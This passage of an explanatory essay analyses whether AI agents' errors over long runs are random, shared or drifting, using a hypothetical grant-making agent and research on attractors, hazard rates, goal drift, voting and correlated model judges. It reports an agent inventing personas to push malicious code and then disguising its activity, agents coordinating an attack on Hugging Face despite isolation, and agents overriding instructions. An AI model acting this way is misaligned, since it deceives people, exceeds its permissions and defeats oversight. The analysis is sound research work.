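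In most cases, the texts at the end of the chains differed significantly from those after one step. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. Testing only one step could be misleading. When told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

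The researchers call the point towards which a chain moves an *attractor*. To locate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 steps, $x_{50}$, from its value in the starting text, $x_0$:

$$x_{50} = a + s\,x_0 .$$

If the slope $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating this rule brings any text closer to $a/(1-s)$, and the strength of the pull is $1-s$. With invented values of $a = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, the attractor is at 0.5. On a positivity scale from −1 to 1, a gloomy text at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one at 0.9 ends at 0.58. The strength is 0.8, so a fifth of the difference between the two texts remains.

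Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. This is mildly reassuring about agents that have to summarise their notes faithfully, but less so about agents that have to decide what to do next. After the first step, the models in the chains also no longer saw the original text, whereas an agent can usually reread its instructions. The study measured properties of writing, so it applies to values only by analogy.

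With both Llama 3 models, the chains separated into two groups, one more positive than the other. A straight line can't represent this because it allows only one attractor. With two attractors, a small random difference early in a chain could decide which group it joins.

A conversation between two copies of a model is another kind of repeated rewriting, since each reply becomes the material for the next. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes conversations between two copies that researchers gave prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, with effusive thanks, Sanskrit, emojis and stretches of blank space; one transcript contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times.

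Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, describes it as a sort of feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it with image models that repeatedly redraw a picture and usually end up with a grotesque caricature. In both cases, a small push at each step would be enough to produce the result if it always pointed the same way.

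Claude Opus 4 reached the same state even when it had a specific task or role. In automated safety tests, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. That figure is a poor guide to how often a working agent would drift like this, because an agent that reads new grant applications all day gets far more outside material than two copies talking to each other.

Later models' conversations ended differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises tests from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 models onwards. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations and 66% of Sonnet 4.6's dwindled to single emojis. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies kept coherently discussing why they couldn't stop.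 The endings varied between models, but the conversations kept falling into recurring patterns.

### How this differs from plain bias

An agent with a simple systematic bias is as biased in its first decision as in its last. If the errors acquire their direction through copying or rewriting, the early decisions scatter around the right answer and the later ones tend to err in the same direction. The trustees could look for this by comparing decisions from the beginning and end of several months' work.

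Repeated runs may also end in different places. In the example with precedents, the share of close calls going to famous applicants averages exactly one half over many months, so pooling the months hides the lean within each one, as it did with the strict and lenient months. The two groups of Llama chains and the different endings of Opus 4.1's conversations suggest that something similar can happen in real models.

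Selection and lopsided checks differ in that they push every run in the same direction. From the outside, their results look like plain bias, but retraining the agent's values wouldn't fix them, because its judgments are already right on average. The charity would have to change its checks or discount the winning estimates.

When an agent copies its own precedents, reversing an early decision matters much more than reversing a late one. If the trustees reverse the first of the 400 close calls, and the agent records the reversal as its precedent, they change the expected outcome of about 133 of the 399 calls that follow. Reversing the two-hundredth changes the expected outcome of only about one later call. With a plain bias, reversing a decision corrects only that decision, whether it comes early or late.

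An early correction has less lasting effect when the attractor is strong, because the chain drifts back. With a slope of 0.2, only a fifth of the correction is left after 50 rewritings. Stopping the chain early can still keep it from reaching the attractor. When researchers let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns and typically never reached the blissful state.

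If the trustees overturn a grant, they also have to correct the agent's record of it. Otherwise, the agent will go on treating the grant as a precedent.

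## What experiments on long runs show

Much of the dispute between these views is about whether the errors in a run are independent and whether they share a direction. Researchers know more about independence, because they can count failures without determining the direction of each one. Most of the failures they have counted are failures of skill rather than values.

### A constant chance of failure

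METR measures an agent by its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person would take. Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, again measured in the person's working time.

The chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, is the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ falls exponentially:

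$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T},$$

where $T$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a similar argument about language models. If each word has a 0.1% chance of making the answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying right. Both arguments assume that failures are independent and that the system never recovers from one.

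A constant hazard rate fitted METR's results for AI agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. It fitted the results for people less well. About half of people succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

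### A declining hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds a second number, the shape $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

The hazard is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, so it is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls over time if $k$ is less than 1. The estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. When $k$ is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

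This led Ord to write in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. The table compares three hazard-rate shapes for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
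| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

With a declining hazard, the agent does better on very long tasks than Ord's first model implied, and worse on short ones. The bottom row also shows that these curves are unreliable far from the data, since nobody measures success on tasks lasting 0.4 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. If that ratio held for the invented agent, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

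Newer models have a lower hazard throughout a task than older models, but it declines over the task at about the same rate.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

METR compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. It doesn't follow the hazard through a single run, so a declining hazard in its data can't show that agents become more reliable as they work.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the decline in the failure rate even if the agent does not become more reliable during a run. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. In the first hour, 25.5% of runs fail. After five hours, 95% of the easy runs are still going but only 3% of the hard ones, so nearly all the remaining runs are easy. The pooled failure rate has dropped to about 2.6% an hour, although the failure rate for each task has not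 changed.

In a 2025 footnote, Ord had raised the possibility that each task has a constant hazard even though the hazard for the whole collection declines. To test this, researchers could give an agent the same task many times and record when each run first goes wrong. If the failure rate still fell as the runs went on, differences between tasks couldn't be the reason, but differences between runs could, for example if some began with a good plan and others with a poor one. The errors within a run would then be correlated because they would share a cause.

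If the charity's agent goes a week without publishing anyone's medical history, that may be partly because of how the agent behaves and partly because few of that week's applications contained medical histories. The week would therefore be a poor guide to how the agent would handle a batch of applications from hospices.

### Sudden losses in edited documents

In the DELEGATE-52 editing test, Laban and colleagues tracked individual runs by scoring each document after every round trip. The three best models corrupted about a quarter of the content, mostly in sudden losses of 10 points or more.

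If errors compounded at a constant rate, each round trip would destroy the same share of what was left. The table compares that prediction, calculated from the first round trip, with the measured scores.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted score after ten | Measured score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
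| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

All four models did better than the prediction. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can't replace a long one.

The risk of a first sudden loss also fell. Among GPT 5.4 runs that had not yet had one, an average of 11% had their first in each of the first four round trips, compared with 4% in each of the last four. These rates are calculated from the researchers' counts. Growing familiarity with the task can't explain the decline, because each instruction opened a new session in which the model saw the current document but not its earlier steps.

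Mixing is a more likely explanation. Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python programs essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Most documents also came with fewer than ten edits, so later round trips often repeated an earlier edit, and a model that has handled an edit once will probably handle it again. GPT 5.4's final score was 87.1 when it repeated a single edit throughout and 66.9 when the edits varied.

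These losses accumulate even if they have no shared direction, because later edits seldom repair earlier damage. Laban and colleagues' method assumes that the chance of one edit exactly reversing another's error is negligible. In a grant budget, by contrast, a pound too much for one kind of applicant can offset a pound too little elsewhere.

The score measures how far a document is from the original, but not in which direction. However, the researchers separated missing content from altered content. For the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content accounted for 70–73% of the damage, so their errors mostly went one way. For the two Claude 4.6 models, it accounted for only 22–27%. Most of their damage was altered content, which is less one-sided but also less likely to be noticed by a reader.

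### Unsanctioned actions in a few runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cluster of errors that look more like value errors. In July 2026, it tested how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It gave the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

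In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainers rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

An agent that deceives strangers to solve a test puzzle is giving the puzzle too much weight. But AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. To the extent that it did, it made a factual mistake.

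If 19 actions fell independently and evenly on 122 runs, the expected number of runs with at least one would be

$$122\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{121}{122}\right)^{19}\right) \approx 17.7 .$$

The actions actually occurred in 10 runs, so they were clustered. One possible reason is that some models are more prone to such behaviour than others. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But calculating the expected number separately for each model lowers the total only to about 16. Mythos 5 alone would be expected to act in about 14 runs but acted in nine, far fewer than chance would normally produce.

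Differences between tasks could explain more of the clustering. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the challenge. If only 15 of the 43 Mythos runs had offered a real temptation (15 is a made-up number for illustration), 17 independent actions would have fallen in about 10 of them, close to the nine runs observed. AISI doubts that the faulty prompts are the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

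The simplest explanation is that many of the actions belonged to the same plan. An agent that has decided to slip code past a maintainer needs a false identity and perhaps a second one, then a message and a cover story. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting plans instead of actions might leave little clustering to explain. But a single bad judgment can affect the rest of a run in this way, and a model that treats each step as independent would not account for that.

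The runs weren't independent of one another either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A new run is independent of earlier ones only if its agent can't access anything they left behind.

The count doesn't show that the agents' errors lean towards recklessness, because the investigators were looking only for overreach and not for timid refusals.

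### Drift under pressure

Experiments on *goal drift*, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal during a run, give more evidence about direction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each agent received one goal, such as low carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, it then received emails and news articles that nudged it towards another, such as profit. These messages contained arguments and complaints but no orders to change its goal. Each stock suited only one of the goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was following.

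The drift score is the share of the budget that goes into the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested four models from 2024 with 20 random seeds each.

Agents drifted whichever way the messages pushed, but further towards low emissions than towards profit. With a brief statement of the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the two were swapped. If we take 0.7 and 0.3 as rough middle values, their average, 0.5, is the effect of pressure in either direction, and half their difference, 0.2, is a lean towards low emissions.

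In the earlier formula, the effect of pressure belongs mostly to the run's quirk $c_r$, because it depends on which messages the agent happens to receive. The lean would belong to the bias $b$ if it came from the models. But Arike and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages may not have been equally persuasive, which would explain some or all of the lean.

The scoring also ignores drift in the unexpected direction. If an agent invests more in the right stocks than it did without pressure, the score is zero, not negative, so random variation alone produces a positive average. If the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 and no bias, the average score would be about 0.04. That is far too small to explain scores above 0.5, but it could explain some of the small ones.

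A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, removed most of the drift. It worked less well when the agent had to change course. In another test, agents first had to pursue profit as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Most drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and still made the right purchases after 64 quarters of pursuing profit.

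Agents were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An agent that doesn't undo its earlier choices makes one-sided errors in favour of them, so the direction of the errors depends on its history.

Drift was much smaller when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the first phase. When the messages stayed the same but nonsense replaced the agent's replies, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as they copy earlier mistakes, although most of these correlations weren't statistically significant.

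### Drift towards security and privacy

In the trading simulation, it was hard to separate a model's preferences from the wording of the messages. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied preferences more directly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, the instruction might require the agent to pass on raw user records because the company had a legal agreement to use them, or to anonymise the records. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the instruction. The researchers tested three pairs of values in both directions, with ten runs per condition.

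Two of the agents, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, drifted mainly towards privacy and security. Told to pass on raw records, GPT-5 mini obeyed when no comments argued against it, but anonymised nearly all the records when comments argued for privacy. Comments arguing the other way had almost no effect on either agent. When its instruction favoured speed over security checks, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. The order of tasks was random, so the rise in violations can't be due to harder tasks coming later.

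Grok Code Fast 1 leaned the other way on privacy. When it had to protect user records but the comments stressed how useful the raw data was, it sometimes passed the records on and told the user it had. A bias shared by all language models would have shown up in all three agents, so these leanings probably come from how each company trained its model.

It is debatable whether drifting towards security is a value error. A company that tells an agent to write passwords into its code might later be glad that the agent refused. In the case of the raw records, the company had considered the matter and had permission, so it is easier to say that the agent gave privacy too much weight. Some violations were also slips. When GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the convenience instruction without any pressure, a second model that checked for deliberate violations found few.

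One result also bears on whether errors are independent. In the tests of speed against security, Grok broke its instruction at all 12 steps of one run and never in any other. If each step in the ten runs of that condition had carried an independent 10% chance of a violation, about seven of the runs would have contained at least one. The errors within a run were instead almost perfectly correlated, which could not be seen from the average violation rate of 10%. It was only one run, however, and Grok may have repeated the code it wrote for the first task.

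### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with more recent models, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models showed essentially no drift under pressure over 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted as before.

The researchers then gave the newer models one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most of the others varied considerably between attempts, even though each began from the same history.

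The same agent can therefore be reliable when it starts with an empty history but unreliable once its history contains errors. A test that always begins with an empty history would miss the danger that a rare early error leads to many later ones.

In a longer version of the test, models correctly invested each new quarter's money but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited, so the portfolio as a whole stayed wrong. This may have been partly a misunderstanding. When told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5 mini went from struggling to following its goal consistently, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all.

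A model's own history can have a similar effect. When Menon and colleagues switched the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. They also ran an emergency-room simulation in which agents ranked patients, and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

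These experiments don't show how often a capable agent would get into such a state by itself. The researchers chose a history in which a weaker model had already gone wrong. They also applied constant pressure in one direction, which most agents wouldn't face in ordinary work.

The conversations in which Dongre and colleagues found that drift levels off don't show the direction of drift either, because the measured gap from GPT-4.1's word probabilities can't be negative. Two conversations could have the same gap even if one had become too formal and the other too chatty. In one test, the models had to keep an academic tone while receiving successive instructions to be more conversational. Llama 3.1 70B settled at a gap of about 15 and the smaller 8B version at about 17.5. These figures show how far each model stayed from the reference, but not whether they erred in the same direction.

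### Restarting many runs from the same point

A more decisive experiment would copy an agent halfway through a run and let the copies continue separately. Suppose that in each of 20 months, the charity saves everything available to its agent after 200 applications, including its notes and past decisions, and starts 20 copies from that point. All 400 copies then judge the same 100 new applications, in different random orders. If each month's copies judged a different set, they might agree with each other only because they had read the same applications.

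The trustees would then score every error by its sign, counting undue favour to famous applicants as positive and undue favour to obscure ones as negative. The possible patterns have different explanations:

| Pattern in the copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative errors balance within every copy | Independent noise |
| Copies from nearly every month favour the same side | A bias common to all runs |
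| Copies from one month favour the same side, but the side differs between months | Each run had acquired its own direction by the halfway point |
| Copies from the same halfway point favour different sides, and each keeps to its side | Chance events after the restart set the direction |

If copies from every month favour fame, the trustees would also need to test copies that start with an empty history. If those favour fame just as strongly from the first application, the agent was biased before it started the work; otherwise, something about the work pushes every run the same way.

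In the earlier example, the scatter of single decisions was 1, the typical quirk of a run was 0.1 and the bias common to all runs was 0.01. If such an experiment had twenty copies each judge 100 applications a month, the average error over those 2,000 decisions would have an uncertainty of about 0.02, so a quirk of 0.1 would stand out clearly.

The charity could not reliably detect the common bias from 20 months of data. The quirks of individual months don't cancel completely, so the average over all 20 would have an uncertainty of about 0.023, more than twice the bias. Making more copies of each month would hardly help. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.005 would take over 400 separate months, which the charity could only get by simulating them.

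Grading 40,000 decisions by hand would be a lot of work, but the charity can test for the effect of fame without doing so. It can put a famous name on half the copies of an application and an obscure name on the other half. Because the trustees want fame to have no effect, the two groups should have the same average score, and any difference shows the size and sign of the error. This doesn't work for a question such as how much weight to give staff wages relative to equipment, where people would still have to decide the right answer.

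The charity could also test what makes the agent's lean persist by deleting its notes in some copies, hiding its past decisions in others, and seeing which change removes the lean. Each copy would need its own isolated files so that it couldn't pick up messages from the others the way the agents in AISI's test did.

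## Whether averaging and checking remove the errors

The charity could also simply have ten copies of its agent score every application, and the trustees could go by the average. The noise model is reassuring largely because random errors should cancel out across attempts, or a second judge should catch them. Both methods depend on the copies making different mistakes from one another, or the judge making different mistakes from the agent.

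### Copies that share their mistakes

Suppose each copy's error on an application has a standard deviation of $s$, and the errors of any two copies on the same application have a correlation of $r$. (In the earlier formula for totals, $r$ linked different decisions in one run. Here it links different copies judging the same thing.) Counting pairs as before, the sum of $k$ errors has a variance of $ks^2(1+(k-1)r)$. Dividing the sum by $k$ to get the average divides the variance by $k^2$, which leaves

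$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

Extra copies shrink only the second term. The table shows an invented case with $s = 10$ points.

| Copies | Typical error of the average, independent copies | Typical error of the average, $r = 0.3$ | Number of independent copies that would do as well as the correlated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
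| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

However many copies the charity runs, they are never worth more than $1/r$ independent ones, or about 3.3 here.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that every copy shares. If every copy adds five points for fame, the average includes those five points too. Similarly, averaging repeated scores from Gemma would not correct its overgenerous scoring of research-council applications.

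### Where averaging and voting work

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each of the graduate-level science questions. Each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and, for each group size, compared ten groups with no answers in common. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, as expected for independent answers, and the bias stayed the same.

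In the earlier example with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6.5, groups of 32 would cut the variance to 0.2 and the total error from 10.5 to 4.2. Error-incoherence would fall from 62% to 5%.

The variance fell so neatly partly because the researchers' method counts any error that a model always makes on a question as bias. Across many questions, these errors would look like a correlation between copies of the model. Averaging doesn't remove them, whether they are counted as bias or as correlation.

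Voting can do even better on the right kind of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

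The researchers made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. They gave it the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins a race to be $k$ votes ahead with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

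With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%, and the system made no errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of eight votes to have a better than 95% chance of solving the puzzle perfectly.

This calculation assumes independent votes. When the researchers sampled 10,000 moves twice, the model got no move wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence, because with an error rate of about one in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 between the attempts would have produced only about one shared error.

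In the full run, the model made repeated errors on a few moves, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model was confused. They also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that an error caused by one wording wouldn't recur in every vote.

The puzzle suited voting because each step was tiny and had one right answer, correct answers were identical and so easy to count, and no disk moved until the vote was over. Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one.

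With value errors, that last condition may fail. Suppose the trustees have no preference in certain close calls, but the charity's agent picks the famous applicant 60% of the time. If copies of the agent vote until one applicant leads by three votes, the famous applicant wins 77% of the time. If the required lead is eight votes, that rises to 96%. Voting on yes-or-no decisions can therefore turn a mild preference into a nearly constant one, while averaging scores leaves a bias unchanged.

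### Work that the agent can't repeat

Ten copies of a model can score an application, and a charity can average the scores before it commits any money. But once an applicant has read a letter, sending another doesn't replace the first. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because these agents usually can't undo their actions.

The copies could vote on a draft before anyone sends it, but someone would have to decide which drafts count as the same, since ten letters almost never match word for word. That decision can contain value errors too. Voting is harder for longer pieces of work because the copies are less likely to agree on every choice. If two copies agree on each of 20 independent choices 90% of the time, they agree on all 20 only 12% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of their method rises exponentially with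 the number of steps in each call.

Splitting the charity's work into tiny steps would also have drawbacks. A copy that sees only one application can't repeat errors from earlier ones, but it also can't make sure that it treats similar applicants alike. And no single step determines how much fame should count, so the trustees would have to put that in the instructions, just as the researchers supplied the strategy for moving the disks. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested models' ability to carry out a plan, not to make one.

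### Separate authors, shared faults

If copies of one model share errors, the charity could try different models. This resembles N-version programming, which predates language models. In that method, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program then ran on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but they often failed on the same cases. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed together on 1,255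 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. According to Shape of Code, there were at least 424 shared failures within each programming language, so programs in all three must have failed on almost the same inputs.

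Majority voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of groups had none. But if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been only about 0.3 failures per group, calculated from the same figures.

The results would roughly fit a case in which 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault. Any group with two or three of those programs would fail whenever the fault mattered, and any other group would outvote it. (The researchers actually found several recurring kinds of bug.)

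Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The charity's instructions have similar gaps where the trustees didn't think to say what matters. If every model fills a gap in the same way, adding another model won't reveal the error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that variety in how programs are written doesn't show whether they fail independently, so models whose work looks different may still make the same errors.

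### Different models with the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

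Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. A charity that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make the same errors.

Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If the 15 models' errors were independent and each model were right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

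Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make shared errors look more common than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer. Similarly, if every model disagreed with the trustees about an applicant, the trustees might be the ones who were wrong.

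Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to value judgments. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. The gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models. At that level, averaging any number of models would reduce error no more than averaging about 1.5 independent ones.

This figure probably overstates the problem, because every model is compared with the same human rating. If the person was too harsh on one résumé, every model will seem too generous to it. Suppose the human ratings contain errors as large as the models' own, and unrelated to them. Models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5, and a measured 0.65 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.3.

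Shared errors also mean that an applicant misjudged by one organisation may be misjudged by the next. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, and accurate models would also have rejected them, so shared errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

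### Judges that resemble the agent

A model that checks another model's work has the same weakness, because it will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how a judge's similarity to a model affects the marks it gives that model. They measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If the actual figure is 91%, it is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also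 counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

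Across 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as accuracy rose. Goel and colleagues worry that as errors become harder to find, people will rely more on AI judges, which will also be more likely to share those errors. Their evidence comes from older models and questions with definite answers, and it doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. But a judge that shares the agent's bias toward famous applicants would tend to approve the awards that need a second look, so the errors it misses could mostly favor those applicants.

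### Copies that influence one another

In these studies, the models shared errors without communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and some of them found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

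Independent noise can't explain these numbers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents (an invented figure) and 700 had attacked independently, only about 19 of those 533 would have joined.

A common bias explains more than random noise does, since nearly all the agents that had the opportunity took part. But it doesn't explain the timing. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one agent found a way in and another confirmed it worked. The agents on the board were also not typical, because many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were already looking for a way to cheat. The investigation covered only agents that used the board, so it can't show how other agents would have responded.

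Some agents had far more influence than others. While active, one coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

A shared event can make copies highly correlated even if each makes its own decision. Suppose that in one out of every ten batches of agents, somebody discovers a way to attack, and each agent in that batch then has an independent 90% chance of joining. Across all batches, an agent has a 9% chance of joining, but the correlation between two agents in the same batch is 0.89. By the earlier formula, a thousand such agents are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones.

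If the charity's ten copies read one another's comments before scoring, the trustees can't count the scores as ten separate opinions. A correlation measured while the copies work separately could be far too low once they can communicate.

### The agent's errors and the checker's

For value errors, the most useful number to measure is the correlation between the agent's errors and its checker's. Suppose each misjudges a fraction $p$ of decisions, and their errors have a correlation of $r$. Both are wrong with probability $p^2 + rp(1-p)$. Dividing by $p$ gives the share of the agent's errors that the checker also makes:

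$$p + r(1-p).$$

| Error rate of each | Errors the checker misses, $r = 0$ | Errors the checker misses, $r = 0.3$ | Errors the checker misses, $r = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 37% | 69% |
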